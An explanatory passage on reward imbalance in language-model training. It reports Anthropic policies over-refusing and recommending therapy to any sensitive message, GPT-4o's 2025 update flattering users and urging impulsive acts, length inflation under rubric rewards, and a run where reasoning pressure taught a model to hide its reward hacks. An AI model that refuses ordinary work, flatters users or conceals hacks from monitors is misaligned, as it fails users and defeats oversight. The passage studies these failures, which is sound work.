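Rewards can also get out of balance unintentionally. Anthropic ran into this in 2022 while training an assistant on the separate helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons described earlier. At one point, many of its policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they might recommend therapy if a user expressed any displeasure.

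Anthropic concluded that these policies had trained too hard on harmlessness and not enough on helpfulness. A model can get a very good harmlessness score by recognising risky requests and declining them, which is easier to learn than giving useful help. The policies' harmlessness scores had risen to the top of the range found in the human comparisons, where the reward model had few training examples, while their helpfulness scores were still well within the usual range.

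Anthropic's method of collecting data made the problem worse. In the harmlessness conversations, workers chose the more harmful of two replies, and the conversation continued from there. This helped find weaknesses, but it did little to teach the model how to reply well several turns into a dangerous conversation, for example by explaining why the request is harmful and trying to talk the user out of it.

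Anthropic partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, so that more of the updates came from prompts where a refusal scores badly. But the reward for answering a sensitive question stayed the same, which may be why traces of the old behaviour remained. To address the cause, Anthropic planned to collect comparisons in which workers chose the best reply to a harmful request.

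### The GPT-4o update

A much more public failure followed in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, made it noticeably more flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes that together these changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting flattery. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably also encouraged flattery.

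An invented example shows how a new reward can dilute an old one. Suppose the main reward gives a candid answer 1 point more than a flattering one, while the new reward gives the flattering answer 1.5 points more. If the new reward has weight w and the main one has the rest, the candid answer leads by

(1 − w) × 1 − w × 1.5 = 1 − 2.5w

The flattering answer scores higher than the candid one once w exceeds 0.4. The last column of the table shows how often an ideal policy would give the candid answer if the starting model gave each answer equally often and the KL penalty had a weight of 0.5.

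| Weight on new reward | Lead of candid answer | Candid answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 88% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 73% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.6 | −0.5 | 27% |

The main reward still favours candour as strongly as before, but it makes up a smaller share of the total. Flattery also becomes more common well before the flattering answer outscores the candid one, so a developer who checks only which answer scores higher would miss the early change.

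Testing each change separately can also miss the problem. If the main reward favours the candid answer by 1 point and two new rewards each favour the flattering answer by 1.5 points, adding either new reward alone with a weight of 0.25 leaves the candid answer ahead by 0.375. Adding both at that weight reduces the main reward's weight to 0.5, and the flattering answer leads by 0.25. OpenAI had tested its changes individually, and each had looked beneficial.

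### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's standard pre-launch tests generally looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they did not identify flattery as the problem. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, but no launch test measured it. OpenAI trusted the positive results over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

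The user trial was a weak safeguard against this fault because OpenAI's measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating used to train the update. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery could be expected to do well. Eisenstein and colleagues saw a similar problem when a judge trained on the same preferences as the reward models failed to detect reward hacking.

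OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. To limit the harm, late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI has since said it will add tests for flattery to its launch process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for stopping a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trial looks good.

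OpenAI's account of what caused the flattery is plausible but hard to check. The company calls it an early assessment and does not disclose the reward weights from before or after the update. It also does not describe a model trained with every change except the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from that reward rather than the other changes. OpenAI also found that the memory feature made the flattery worse in some conversations.

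### Two faults with a comparison run

Naver trained its consultation specialist in two ways, so it could be more definite about a problem in the reward. In one run, the grader checked each criterion separately and the developers added up the points. In the other, the grader read the whole list of criteria and gave an overall rating.

After 200 steps, the run trained on the sum of the points scored 56.2 on a set of difficult health conversations, compared with 50.5 for the run trained on a single overall rating. But its answers were about twice as long. After an adjustment for length, it scored 3.8 and the single-rating run scored 31.9, and Naver chose the single rating. Naver's explanation for the longer answers is that meeting each extra criterion added points to the sum, so the policy kept adding material. An overall rating stops rising once the grader no longer counts extra detail as an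 improvement.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), uses a small training run, not part of any production model, to estimate what happens when training puts pressure on a model's written reasoning. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run, while terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, which is good evidence that the pressure taught the model not to mention its hacks.
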